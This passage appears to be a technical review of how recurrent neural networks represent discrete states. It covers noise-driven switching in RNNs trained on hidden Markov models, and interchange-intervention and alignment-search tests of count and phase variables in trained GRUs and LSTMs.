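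An optimal transport distance is the smallest total distance over all ways of pairing sequences from the two batches. The best pairing takes a long time to compute, and it can change abruptly, so gradients cannot pass through it. Torre and colleagues used a loss called the Sinkhorn divergence, which avoids both problems by letting each sequence pair partly with several others. They also replaced the random draw of a symbol with a smooth approximation during training.

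They used three kinds of HMM:

- In a linear chain, two to five states stand in a row, and the source can move only to a neighbouring state. One end emits the first symbol with probability 0.99 and the other end emits the third symbol with probability 0.99. The states in between mix these two symbols in even steps. The second symbol always has probability 0.01.
- In the fully connected HMM, each of three states favours a different symbol, and the source can move from any state to any other.
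- In the cyclic HMM, four states form a ring, and the source can move in both directions. Each state favours a pair of symbols.

For the chains, Torre and colleagues trained each combination of 50, 150 or 200 hidden units and 1, 10, 100 or 200 noise inputs three times. They trained every network on 30,000 sequences of 30 to 100 symbols, with shorter sequences for the longer chains because training became less reliable as the number of HMM states grew. They analysed only the runs that converged.

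They measured success in four ways. The first was the distance between generated and target sequences after pairing, with the distance between two batches from the HMM itself as a baseline. The others were how often each symbol followed another, how often each symbol occurred overall, and how often the output changed from one step to the next. They report a good match on all four but show results only for the first two. Adding noise inputs improved the match, while increasing the number of hidden units beyond 150 hardly helped. Most of their analysis therefore concerns networks with 150 hidden units and 100 noise inputs.

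### A single fixed point without input

When Torre and colleagues switched off the noise and started a trained network from random hidden states, it always settled at the same fixed point. They found no separate attractors for the states of the HMM. With the noise on, the hidden state moved in one direction around a closed orbit. It moved slowly through some regions, each with a different most likely output symbol, and quickly between them. Networks trained on the fully connected and cyclic HMMs had several such orbits, each joining a pair of slow regions.

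The single fixed point is weaker evidence against discrete states than it seems, because the networks never received zero input in training. Their input was a vector of 100 independent Gaussian numbers, which almost always has a length between 8 and 12. Training therefore did not directly constrain how the networks behave without noise.

Zero input also doesn't reproduce the average effect of the noise, even though the noise averages zero. A ReLU unit with a total input of 0 outputs 0. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to that input raises the unit's average output to about 0.4, because the unit replaces only the negative values with 0. Noise therefore acts partly like a steady positive input.

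The update equation also prevents the network from learning the expected solution, one stable fixed point per HMM state at zero input. The equation has no bias term, the constant that most networks add to each unit's input. Without biases and input, multiplying a hidden state by any positive number multiplies the next one by the same number. If a nonzero hidden state were a fixed point, every positive multiple of it would be one too. None of them could attract all its neighbours, so the only possible attracting fixed point is 0.

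By the same argument, doubling the noise should double the hidden state at every step, so an orbit's size should be proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. Torre and colleagues report instead that the size grows linearly with the variance, which they varied from 0.1 to 4. Raising the variance from 1 to 4 would double the size according to the equation, but quadruple it if size were proportional to variance. Either the trained networks had biases that the equation omits, or the reported relationship is only roughly linear over this range.

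Two units are enough to show how a network can have discrete states that exist only while it receives noise:

a′ = ReLU(0.9a − 3b + noise)

b′ = ReLU(0.9b − 3a + noise)

Each unit gets its own Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Without the noise, both activations shrink by at least 10% per step, so the network's only fixed point is at 0. If a is 2 and b is 0, the second unit stays off unless its noise exceeds 6, which practically never happens. The unit that is on keeps the other off until noise brings the active unit's activation close to 0, and then either unit can take over.

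A search for fixed points at zero input would miss these two states. Averaging the update over the noise gives a different map, with two attracting fixed points near (1, 0) and (0, 1). Searching the averaged update of the trained networks for fixed points would be a fairer test of whether they have one attractor per state, though averaging leaves out the fluctuations that cause the switches.

### Clusters, kick-zones and transitions

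Since the fixed point explained little, Torre and colleagues examined how the networks behave in different parts of the hidden-state space while receiving noise. They ran short simulations from each location and counted the steps until a different symbol became the most likely one. They call the average count the residency time and use it to divide the space into three zones. They also counted how often the leading score switched between rising and falling before the most likely symbol changed.

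| Zone | Residency time | Reversals of the leading score | Small differences between hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | more than 8 steps | about 5–20 | shrink in nearly all directions |
| Kick-zone | 2–8 steps | about 2–4 | grow in a few directions |
| Transition | less than 2 steps | less than 1 | few reversals, with a steady flow to the next cluster |

In a test of where noise matters, 30 runs started from the same hidden state with identical, partly different or completely different noise. Runs that started in a transition stayed close together even with completely different noise. Runs that started in a cluster spread out, and some crossed the kick-zone while others returned to the cluster. Noise therefore largely determines when the network leaves a cluster but has little effect on where it goes afterwards.

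The residency times alone would not be strong evidence for three zones. Any system that stays somewhere for a while and then switches has places with long, medium and short average waits, and the researchers chose the cut-offs at 2 and 8 steps. The other measurements are more informative because the number of reversals has two separate peaks and the directions in which differences grow are concentrated in the kick-zones. Torre and colleagues found the same pattern for every HMM they used.

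These zones can also be used to test whether the clusters act as the states of the HMM. In the two-state chain, the source leaves its state with probability 0.05 at each step, however long it has been there. A region of hidden states acts exactly like an HMM state only if the network has the same probability of leaving it from every point, which is the random counterpart of the region condition. The networks fail this test if each region includes all the hidden states that favour one symbol. The average wait for a switch is more than 8 steps in a cluster and less than 2 just before the switch, whereas in the HMM it is always 20 steps. The hidden state therefore carries information about an approaching switch that the HMM state does not. An observer who sees only the symbols may be unable to detect this.

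### Kick neurons and the populations that drive them

In the network trained on the two-state chain, Torre and colleagues traced the switches to six units, which they call kick neurons. These form two groups of three, one for each direction of switching. Before a switch, while the network is still in its starting cluster, the total input to the group for that direction is strongly negative, so the units are off. In the kick-zone, this input is close to zero, so a little noise is enough to turn the units on. During the transition, the input becomes positive.

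The units within each group excite one another and inhibit the other group. Two larger populations, with about 70 units in total, are connected in the same way. Each population also excites one group of kick neurons and inhibits the other. Torre and colleagues think that these populations add up the noise until it turns on a group of kick neurons.

To test this account, they scaled either the activity of the kick neurons or the noise that reaches them through the larger populations. They ran each altered network for 60 steps from the same starting points and with the same noise as an unaltered one.

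| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Kick neurons silenced | the network stays in its current cluster |
| Noise to the matching population removed | the network stays in its current cluster |
| Kick-neuron activity doubled | the network switches but overshoots the next cluster |
| Noise from the matching population doubled | the network switches but overshoots the next cluster |
| Same changes to units outside the two populations | switching continues |

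These results are good evidence that switching depends on the kick neurons and the noise that drives them. A two-state source with a switching probability of 0.05 would stay in the same state for 60 steps about 5% of the time, but the unaltered runs with identical noise rule out chance as the explanation.

These experiments are weaker evidence that the kick neurons start the switch. Doubling the activation of a unit that is off leaves it at zero, so the doubling experiment could only strengthen a switch that was already under way. A more direct test would briefly turn on one group while the network is deep inside a cluster and check whether the network switches at once.

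The kick neurons may also help keep the network in the cluster it has switched to. According to an appendix, each group stays on in the cluster after its transition, so one group is on in each cluster and the other is off. This resembles the one-unit-per-state coding in Omlin and Giles's hand-built automata. If the kick neurons hold the network in its new cluster, silencing them would prevent a switch even if something else had started it.

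The two groups are also connected like the pairs of units that Tiňo and colleagues analysed, which can have several attracting fixed points if the connections are strong enough. The trained network's wiring therefore resembles a discrete two-state memory more closely than one would expect from its single fixed point at zero input.

### Chains with more states

Networks trained on chains of three, four or five states still had one orbit with two main clusters, and longer chains did not add slow regions. Torre and colleagues found that the output weights changed instead. As the number of states grew, the directions in hidden-state space that determine the three scores became less aligned with the plane of the orbit, so movement around the orbit changed the output probabilities more gradually. They conclude that the networks represent finer distinctions by adjusting how they read outputs from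 a single orbit.

The way they built the chains suggests a simpler reason. They set the probability of moving to a given neighbour so that the source always has a 5% chance of going from one end to the other in the fewest possible steps. The source therefore has to move much more often in longer chains. The averages in this table follow from those probabilities.

| States in the chain | Probability of moving to a given neighbour | Average stay in an end state | Average stay in an inner state | Average time from one end to the other |
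|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 20 steps | – | 20 steps |
| 3 | 0.224 | 4.5 steps | 2.2 steps | 13 steps |
| 4 | 0.368 | 2.7 steps | 1.4 steps | 16 steps |
| 5 | 0.473 | 2.1 steps | 1.1 steps | 21 steps |

In the five-state chain, the source leaves an inner state almost immediately, but the half of the chain it is in changes slowly. A region where the network stays for more than 8 steps can represent that half, but cannot represent a single state of this chain or of the three- and four-state chains. Two slow regions with a graded output between them are therefore a sensible approximation of the source.

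This makes the longer chains a poor test of whether networks form one discrete region per state. A better test would add states while keeping the source in each state for a long time, for example with a five-state chain in which the source moves to each neighbour with probability 0.025. The fully connected HMM comes closer to such a test because each state most often emits a different symbol, and the network trained on it did form three slow regions.

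### Whether the switching is regular

Torre and colleagues interpret the mechanism as self-induced stochastic resonance, in which noise makes a system oscillate almost regularly without any periodic input. Zhu and Nakao analyse this effect in *Stochastic periodic orbits in fast-slow systems with self-induced stochastic resonance* (2021), using the FitzHugh–Nagumo model, a simplified neuron with one fast and one slow variable. The fast variable can rest on either of two branches separated by a barrier. While it rests on one, the slow variable gradually lowers the barrier.

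The average time noise takes to push the fast variable over the barrier grows exponentially with the barrier's height. As the barrier falls, a small further drop is therefore enough to change a jump from almost impossible to almost certain. The jumps happen at nearly the same point in every cycle, so the oscillation has a nearly constant period.

Stronger noise can push the fast variable over a higher barrier, so it jumps earlier. In a version of the model made of straight-line pieces, the slow variable moves between 5 and −5 without noise. Zhu and Nakao calculate that at a noise strength of 0.1, the jumps come when it reaches about −3.98 and 4.39. Their formula gives a period of about 445 time units, compared with about 690 without noise. One way to recognise the effect is by a period that is nearly constant at any one noise strength but changes with the strength.

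In a two-state HMM with a switching probability of 0.05 per step, by contrast, the time spent in each state follows a geometric distribution with a mean of 20 steps and a standard deviation of 19.5. The standard measure of regularity is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is 0 for a perfectly periodic sequence of events and 1 for events that occur at random at a constant rate (Yamakou and Jost, 2019, *Control of coherence resonance by self-induced stochastic resonance*). For this HMM it is 0.97.

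A network could match the average switching rate without matching this distribution. The table compares the HMM with two invented alternatives. One passes through two stages before it switches, with a 0.1 probability of leaving each stage at each step, and the other switches exactly every 20 steps.

| Rule for switching | Mean stay | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Stays of at most 5 steps | Stays of more than 40 steps |
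|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMM, probability 0.05 per step | 20 | 19.5 | 0.97 | 23% | 13% |
| Two stages | 20 | 13.4 | 0.67 | 8% | 8% |
| Fixed period | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

If each state always emits its own symbol, all three rules produce the same long-run symbol frequencies, change the output equally often, and give the same frequencies for one symbol following another. Three of the four measures of success therefore do not distinguish between the rules.

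The Sinkhorn loss can in principle distinguish the HMM's switching from the fixed-period rule, because it compares whole sequences. A sequence of 100 symbols from the HMM contains about five switches on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, while the fixed-period rule almost always gives exactly five. But the loss compares finite batches with blurred pairings, so a low value does not establish how closely the lengths of the stays match. Torre and colleagues show that the average switching rate approached the target during training, but they do not compare the distributions of stay lengths in the article or its appendices.

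The paper's two main claims, that the network closely reproduces the two-state HMM and that its switching resembles self-induced stochastic resonance, are hard to reconcile. The most distinctive feature of that resonance is quasi-periodic switching, but a network that switched quasi-periodically would produce too few very short and very long stays in each state to match the HMM. The mean activity of the units does show the two groups alternating, but any two-state switch would produce this pattern, whether its timing was regular or not.

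The other findings fit random switching at least as well. In the clusters, small differences between hidden states shrink, so the hidden state soon stops reflecting how long the network has been there. Noise then has to push the network out, as in the noisy version of tanh(2h + u). When this happens rarely, the probability of leaving per step stays nearly constant, as in the HMM. The runs that started in a cluster and returned to it after different noise also suggest that noise drives the escape. A slow build-up of activity in the larger populations would instead make the stays more regular in length, so measuring those lengths would show which effect is stronger.

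Yamakou and Jost distinguish two ways that noise can produce regular oscillations: self-induced stochastic resonance and coherence resonance. In the FitzHugh–Nagumo model, self-induced stochastic resonance needs noise on the fast variable, while coherence resonance occurs when noise acts on the slow variable and the system is close to the point where it would oscillate without noise. Torre and colleagues describe noise that builds up in slow populations before it turns on the fast kick neurons. In terms of where the noise acts, this is closer to coherence resonance.

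Neither comparison would hold without biases. Multiplying all the noise by a positive constant would then multiply every hidden state and every score by the same constant, so the same symbol would have the highest score at each step. The switches would happen at the same times, although the size of the orbit would change. Both kinds of resonance require the noise strength to affect the timing or regularity of the oscillation. Measuring the mean and the coefficient of variation of the stays at several noise strengths would therefore test the interpretation directly and show whether biases matter.

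### Other sources and other networks

Torre and colleagues acknowledge that their HMMs are simple, with symmetric transitions and only two or three output symbols. They mention but do not present preliminary results on animal behaviour that suggest the mechanism is more general.

In these HMMs, the probability of moving from one state to another equals the probability of moving back, so an output sequence has the same statistics when read backwards. The data therefore doesn't require the network's hidden state to travel in one direction around a loop. A source that tends to visit its states in the order A, B, C would require some directed motion. Comparing networks trained on both kinds of source would show whether the orbits depend on the task.

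No independent group seems to have published a replication of the experiment yet. The closest later work, *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks* (Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely, 2026), builds noisy networks that do have several attracting states. These networks have tanh units, run in continuous time and receive a constant input as well as noise. They learn a motion specified by its direction, speed and amount of noise at each point of a low-dimensional space, rather than learning from output sequences.

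One system moves in an energy landscape with several minima, and an external input tilts the landscape to select one. Another visits its attractors in a fixed order without external input. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues show that a network with symmetric connections can only move toward lower energy, so any circulating motion must come from asymmetric connections.

Noisy RNNs can therefore switch between separate attractors, but these researchers specified the attractors in the training target. Whether a network would learn them from output sequences alone remains open. Training networks with explicit biases on HMMs that stay in each state for many steps would be a more direct test, because both the update equation and the source would then allow one stable region per state.

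## Interventions on the variables inside the network

Silencing the kick neurons removed activity. An interchange intervention instead replaces part of a network's hidden state with the same part from another run. If that part stores a count, the network should continue as if it had reached the other run's count. This tests whether the network uses a stored value, which neither a cluster plot nor a regression on the hidden states can do.

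### Swapping one variable between two runs

The procedure starts from a guess about the program that the network carries out:

1. Propose a program with discrete variables that solves the task, and choose one variable.
2. Choose the part of the hidden state that should carry this variable.
3. Run the network on two inputs, called the target and the source, and stop each run at some step.
4. Replace the chosen part of the target's hidden state with the same part of the source's.
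5. Let the network continue from the altered hidden state.
6. Make the same replacement in the program, and check whether the two outputs agree.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because the researcher first proposes the program and then looks for it in the network.

In one task, a network reads some demonstration symbols and a trigger, then must produce the same number of response symbols followed by an end symbol. One program for this task, called Up-Down, has two variables, a count and a phase. The count rises by 1 for each demonstration symbol and falls by 1 for each response symbol. The phase is 0 before the trigger and 1 after it. The program ends when the count is 0 and the phase is 1.

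Suppose a two-unit network solves the task with the hidden state (count + phase, count − phase). Then half the sum of the units is the count, and half their difference is the phase.

| Hidden state | Units | Count | Phase | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, after 3 demonstrations, the trigger and 1 response | (3, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 responses, end |
| Source, after 5 demonstrations | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 | more demonstrations or the trigger |
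| Target with the source's count | (6, 4) | 5 | 1 | 5 responses, end |
| Target with the source's phase | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 | more demonstrations or the trigger |
| Target with the source's first unit | (5, 1) | 3 | 2 | none |

Swapping single units can fail, as the last row shows, because each unit's activation depends on both variables. Here the swap produces a count that neither run had and a phase that does not exist.

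### Learning which part to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the right directions by training. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced it to replace a brute-force search. The altered hidden state is

h_new = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Q h_target + D Q h_source]

Here Q is a rotation of the hidden-state space, I is the identity matrix, and D has 1s on its diagonal for the rotated coordinates assigned to the variable and 0s elsewhere. In the example, Q turns the plane by 45° and D selects the coordinate that holds the count. With the network's weights fixed, gradient descent adjusts Q until the network's outputs after a swap match the program's.

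The researcher then tests the learned rotation on new pairs of runs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the program's. If the score is low, either the network does not represent the variable in this form or the search failed to find it.

### Count and phase in trained networks

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied this method to GRUs and LSTMs trained on the counting task above. The sequences had 1 to 20 demonstrations, but the training set omitted those with 4, 9, 14 or 17. All the networks they analysed solved more than 99% of test sequences, including those with the omitted numbers.

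The task had three versions. In the first, each demonstration could be any of three symbols, and the response used a fourth. In the second, the demonstrations all used one symbol and the response used another. In the third, both used the same symbol, so the network had to treat it differently before and after the trigger.

Grant and colleagues tested the Up-Down program against Up-Up, which counts the demonstrations and the responses separately and ends when the two counts are equal. Besides rotations, they tried a broader class of invertible linear maps, which don't require the directions for two variables to be at right angles. The table gives the accuracy for one variable of each program. A swap counted as correct only if the network produced every remaining response and the end symbol in the right place.

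| Network | Map | Variable | Three demonstration symbols | One demonstration symbol | Shared symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | rotation | count (Up-Down) | 95% | 91% | 37% |
| GRU | rotation | demonstrations (Up-Up) | 48% | 61% | 25% |
| GRU | linear | count (Up-Down) | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| GRU | linear | demonstrations (Up-Up) | 92% | 98% | 97% |
| LSTM | rotation | count (Up-Down) | 99% | 99% | 96% |
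| LSTM | rotation | demonstrations (Up-Up) | 54% | 41% | 86% |
| LSTM | linear | count (Up-Down) | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| LSTM | linear | demonstrations (Up-Up) | 98% | 99% | 98% |

The scores for the phase were within two points of those for the count in every case. The two runs are in the same phase in about half of the pairs, so a swap that changed nothing would be right about half the time. Against that baseline, the rotation results for networks with separate symbols are strong evidence for count and phase variables. The 37% for GRUs with a shared symbol is below the baseline. Each swap replaced at least 16 of the 128 coordinates, which evidently damaged other information.

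The GRUs with a shared symbol seem to work differently. Grant and colleagues plotted the hidden states of one such network along the two directions in which they varied most. During the demonstrations, the states moved along a line. At the trigger, they jumped to the start of a parallel line and moved along it in the same direction, at a speed that depended on the number of demonstrations. This looks more like covering a fixed distance in larger or smaller steps than like counting down.

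However, plots can mislead. In a 20-unit LSTM from the same article, two units followed the count closely, so a plot of either would have suggested a counter. Swapping both units between runs gave the right output only 40% of the time, and the errors had no consistent pattern.

### Whether the count is discrete

Grant and colleagues describe the variables as graded, or "symbol-like", because the success of swapping one count for another depended on the counts involved. In GRUs with three demonstration symbols, accuracy after a swap fell fairly smoothly as the counts got larger and as the two counts got further apart. If the network stored each number as an unrelated code, replacing 3 with 4 should be no easier than replacing 3 with 17.

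The two effects are hard to separate, because any two counts that differ by 15 must include one of at least 15. Large counts are also rarer in the data, since every sequence passes through small counts but only those with many demonstrations reach large ones. This imbalance affected the training of both the networks and the rotations, so some of the failures may come from a rotation that is less accurate for large counts. Grant and colleagues mention the imbalance as a possible cause but did not test it.

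In the 20-unit LSTM, a fitted linear map assigned the count a single direction, and swaps along that direction worked 83% of the time. The count moved along it in roughly equal steps, except that it went one step too far at the trigger and jumped back two at the first response. The phase stayed near one value before the trigger but varied somewhat with the count afterward. The numbers are therefore distinct but lie in order along a line, as in the hand-built example. The linear update in that example would preserve any error in the count.

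### A different program that also passes

With linear maps, the Up-Up program scored above 95% on the GRUs with a shared symbol, although it stores two numbers where Up-Down stores only their difference. Grant and colleagues suggest this is possible because Up-Down's count is the difference between Up-Up's two counts. But a network that stored only that difference and the phase could not pass. It would be in the same hidden state after six demonstrations and two responses as after nine demonstrations and five responses, and no map could recover both demonstration counts from that one state. The networks must therefore retain more than the Up-Down program needs, which means they have redundant states compared with the minimal automaton.

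A network can retain the extra information without using it. Suppose a network stores the remaining count c in one unit and the number of responses so far, r, in another, and only c affects the output. This network counts down, but a linear map can still recover from its units c + r and r, the two counts of the Up-Up program.

Suppose the target has six demonstrations and two responses, so c = 4 and r = 2, and the source has nine demonstrations. Replacing c + r with 9 while keeping r = 2 makes c = 7. The network then produces seven more responses, as Up-Up would. The test succeeds even though r has no effect on the output in an ordinary run.

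No rotation of these two units works, because the direction along which c + r grows fastest is at 45° to both units. A swap along it also changes r and makes c = 5.5. This may be why rotations separated the two programs in most of the networks while linear maps hardly did.

Linear maps did not make every program fit. Grant and colleagues wrote a third program based on the bar-filling pattern in the plot. For its main variable, the linear map reached 89% on a GRU with a shared symbol and 72% on one with three demonstration symbols. This result is a useful control, but it is also puzzling, because the program modelled on the network's visible behaviour scored ten points lower than Up-Down, which the plot seems to contradict. Grant and colleagues therefore conclude only that a linear map can recover a separate count and phase and control the network through them, not that this network has those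 variables.

### Why the map needs a limit

If the map can be any invertible function, almost every program fits. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable.
- Different inputs give different hidden states in every layer.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
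- The order of the program's steps can be matched to the order of the layers.
- The network solves the task.

The map can then act as a lookup table. Since every input has its own hidden state, the map can identify the target and the source and make the swap produce a hidden state that gives the program's answer. The map then implements the program's logic, and the network contributes little more than its output layer.

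The proof covers only programs without loops, and Sutter and colleagues did not test recurrent networks, but the second assumption is still relevant to them. In exact arithmetic, contraction shrinks the difference between two histories but need not remove it, so an unrestricted map could use differences that the network is erasing. If rounding makes the two hidden states identical, as in the networks whose units were designed to take only two values, no map can distinguish the two histories.

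Their experiments suggest that such maps can be learned. They used language models with up to 410 million parameters and a task in which the model must name the person who receives an object. The proposed program had one variable, the order in which the two names appear. A flexible nonlinear map reached nearly perfect accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to that accuracy only on the fully trained model.

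The usual reply is that researchers must restrict the map before they run the test. Otherwise their choice of map can determine the result, as the choice of partition can in Kolen and Pollack's observers' paradox. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the problem to older arguments that any physical system can be read as any computation. Requiring the system and the program to agree under interventions is stricter than requiring their states to match, but it leaves open which maps to allow.

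The design of recurrent networks gives some reason to restrict the maps to linear ones. The standard update begins by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix, so each unit can read any linear direction in one step, whereas decoding a nonlinear code takes further computation. Sutter and colleagues object that networks compute nonlinear functions, so there is no guarantee that they store information linearly. They advise using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear storage.

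The further restriction to rotations is harder to defend for some networks. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged but changes which directions are at right angles. Whether a rotation succeeds can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. This argument does not apply directly to GRUs, because their units have a fixed range.

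Testing whether a map generalises is a better safeguard than restricting it to a fixed class. When Sutter and colleagues trained their nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, as expected of a lookup table. Geiger and colleagues also argue that generalisation and prediction are the most useful approach to the question. For the counting networks, a demanding test would be to train the map on counts up to 10 and test it on counts up to 20.

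Even a restricted map can combine features that the network keeps separate. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with a neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing weights. If a map combines this neuron with the direction that makes the next verb singular or plural, swapping the combined direction makes gender seem to control the verb's number. Using linear maps, they found such combinations in trained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The unused response count in the example above works the same way.

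### Positions stored by magnitude

Restricting the map has a drawback too, because a network may store its variables in a form that the restriction excludes. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found such a case in GRUs that had to read up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them. They used DAS at the end of the input to test the natural guess that the hidden state has a separate subspace for each position, and then tested a version with one subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols.

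Neither intervention worked for the smallest networks. Csordás and colleagues noticed that these networks' gates, which control how much new input enters the hidden state, closed gradually over the sequence. Each symbol therefore seemed to add the same pattern to the hidden state at any position, but at a smaller scale the later it appeared.

Decimal digits work in a similar way. The number 4.72 stores the sequence 4, 7, 2 on a single line. Changing the second digit from 7 to 5 means subtracting 0.2, whatever the other digits are. But the line has only one coordinate, so no direction belongs to the second digit alone, and swapping that coordinate with another number's replaces all three digits. The GRU reads its sequence starting with the symbol stored at the largest scale. It outputs this dominant symbol, receives it back as input, and removes it from the hidden state, which leaves the next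 symbol dominant.

To test this account, Csordás and colleagues learned a pattern for each symbol and a scale for each position. To replace a symbol, they subtracted its pattern, multiplied by the scale for its position, and added the new symbol's pattern at the same scale.

| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the task | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
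| Swap: one subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap: one subspace per pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Replacement by scaled patterns | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The last method reached only 21% on networks of 64 units when the main parameters that make the scale depend on position were fixed, so its success on small networks depends on the learned scales. A researcher who had tried only linear subspaces would have concluded that these networks do not store the symbols separately. In the largest networks, both the linear swap and the scaled replacement work, so this is another case where two descriptions pass the intervention test on one network. Csordás and colleagues think the scaled replacement succeeds there because it imitates the sharper gates of those networks closely enough.

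These networks store about 20 trillion discrete sequences as small differences in continuous values. Numerical precision limits how many symbols they can store, much as it limited the networks that counted by approaching a fixed point.

### Discrete values and continuous storage

Interchange interventions can test whether the network stores the count and the phase separately, which can't be determined from a cluster that corresponds to "two responses left". A swap also combines parts of two runs into a hidden state that may never occur naturally. If the network then continues correctly, the mixed state behaves like the right automaton state, at least for the continuations tested. This extends the evidence for the region condition beyond the hidden states that ordinary strings reach. Fixed points show where the hidden state settles, but not which variable each direction encodes.

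The test can become trivial for a program with only one variable, because replacing a recurrent network's whole hidden state always transfers the source run's behaviour. On parity, the tanh unit with two attractors and the counter h′ = h + x both pass the test when the whole state is swapped, although they store the parity differently.

The test also can't detect error correction, because every swapped value comes from an actual run. Inserting a value that no run produces would be more informative. In the counting networks, a researcher could set the count halfway between 4 and 5 and let the network continue. If the network corrects errors, the count should move towards a whole number over the next few steps. If it integrates, as the hand-built example does, the count should stay halfway between whole numbers as the network counts down.
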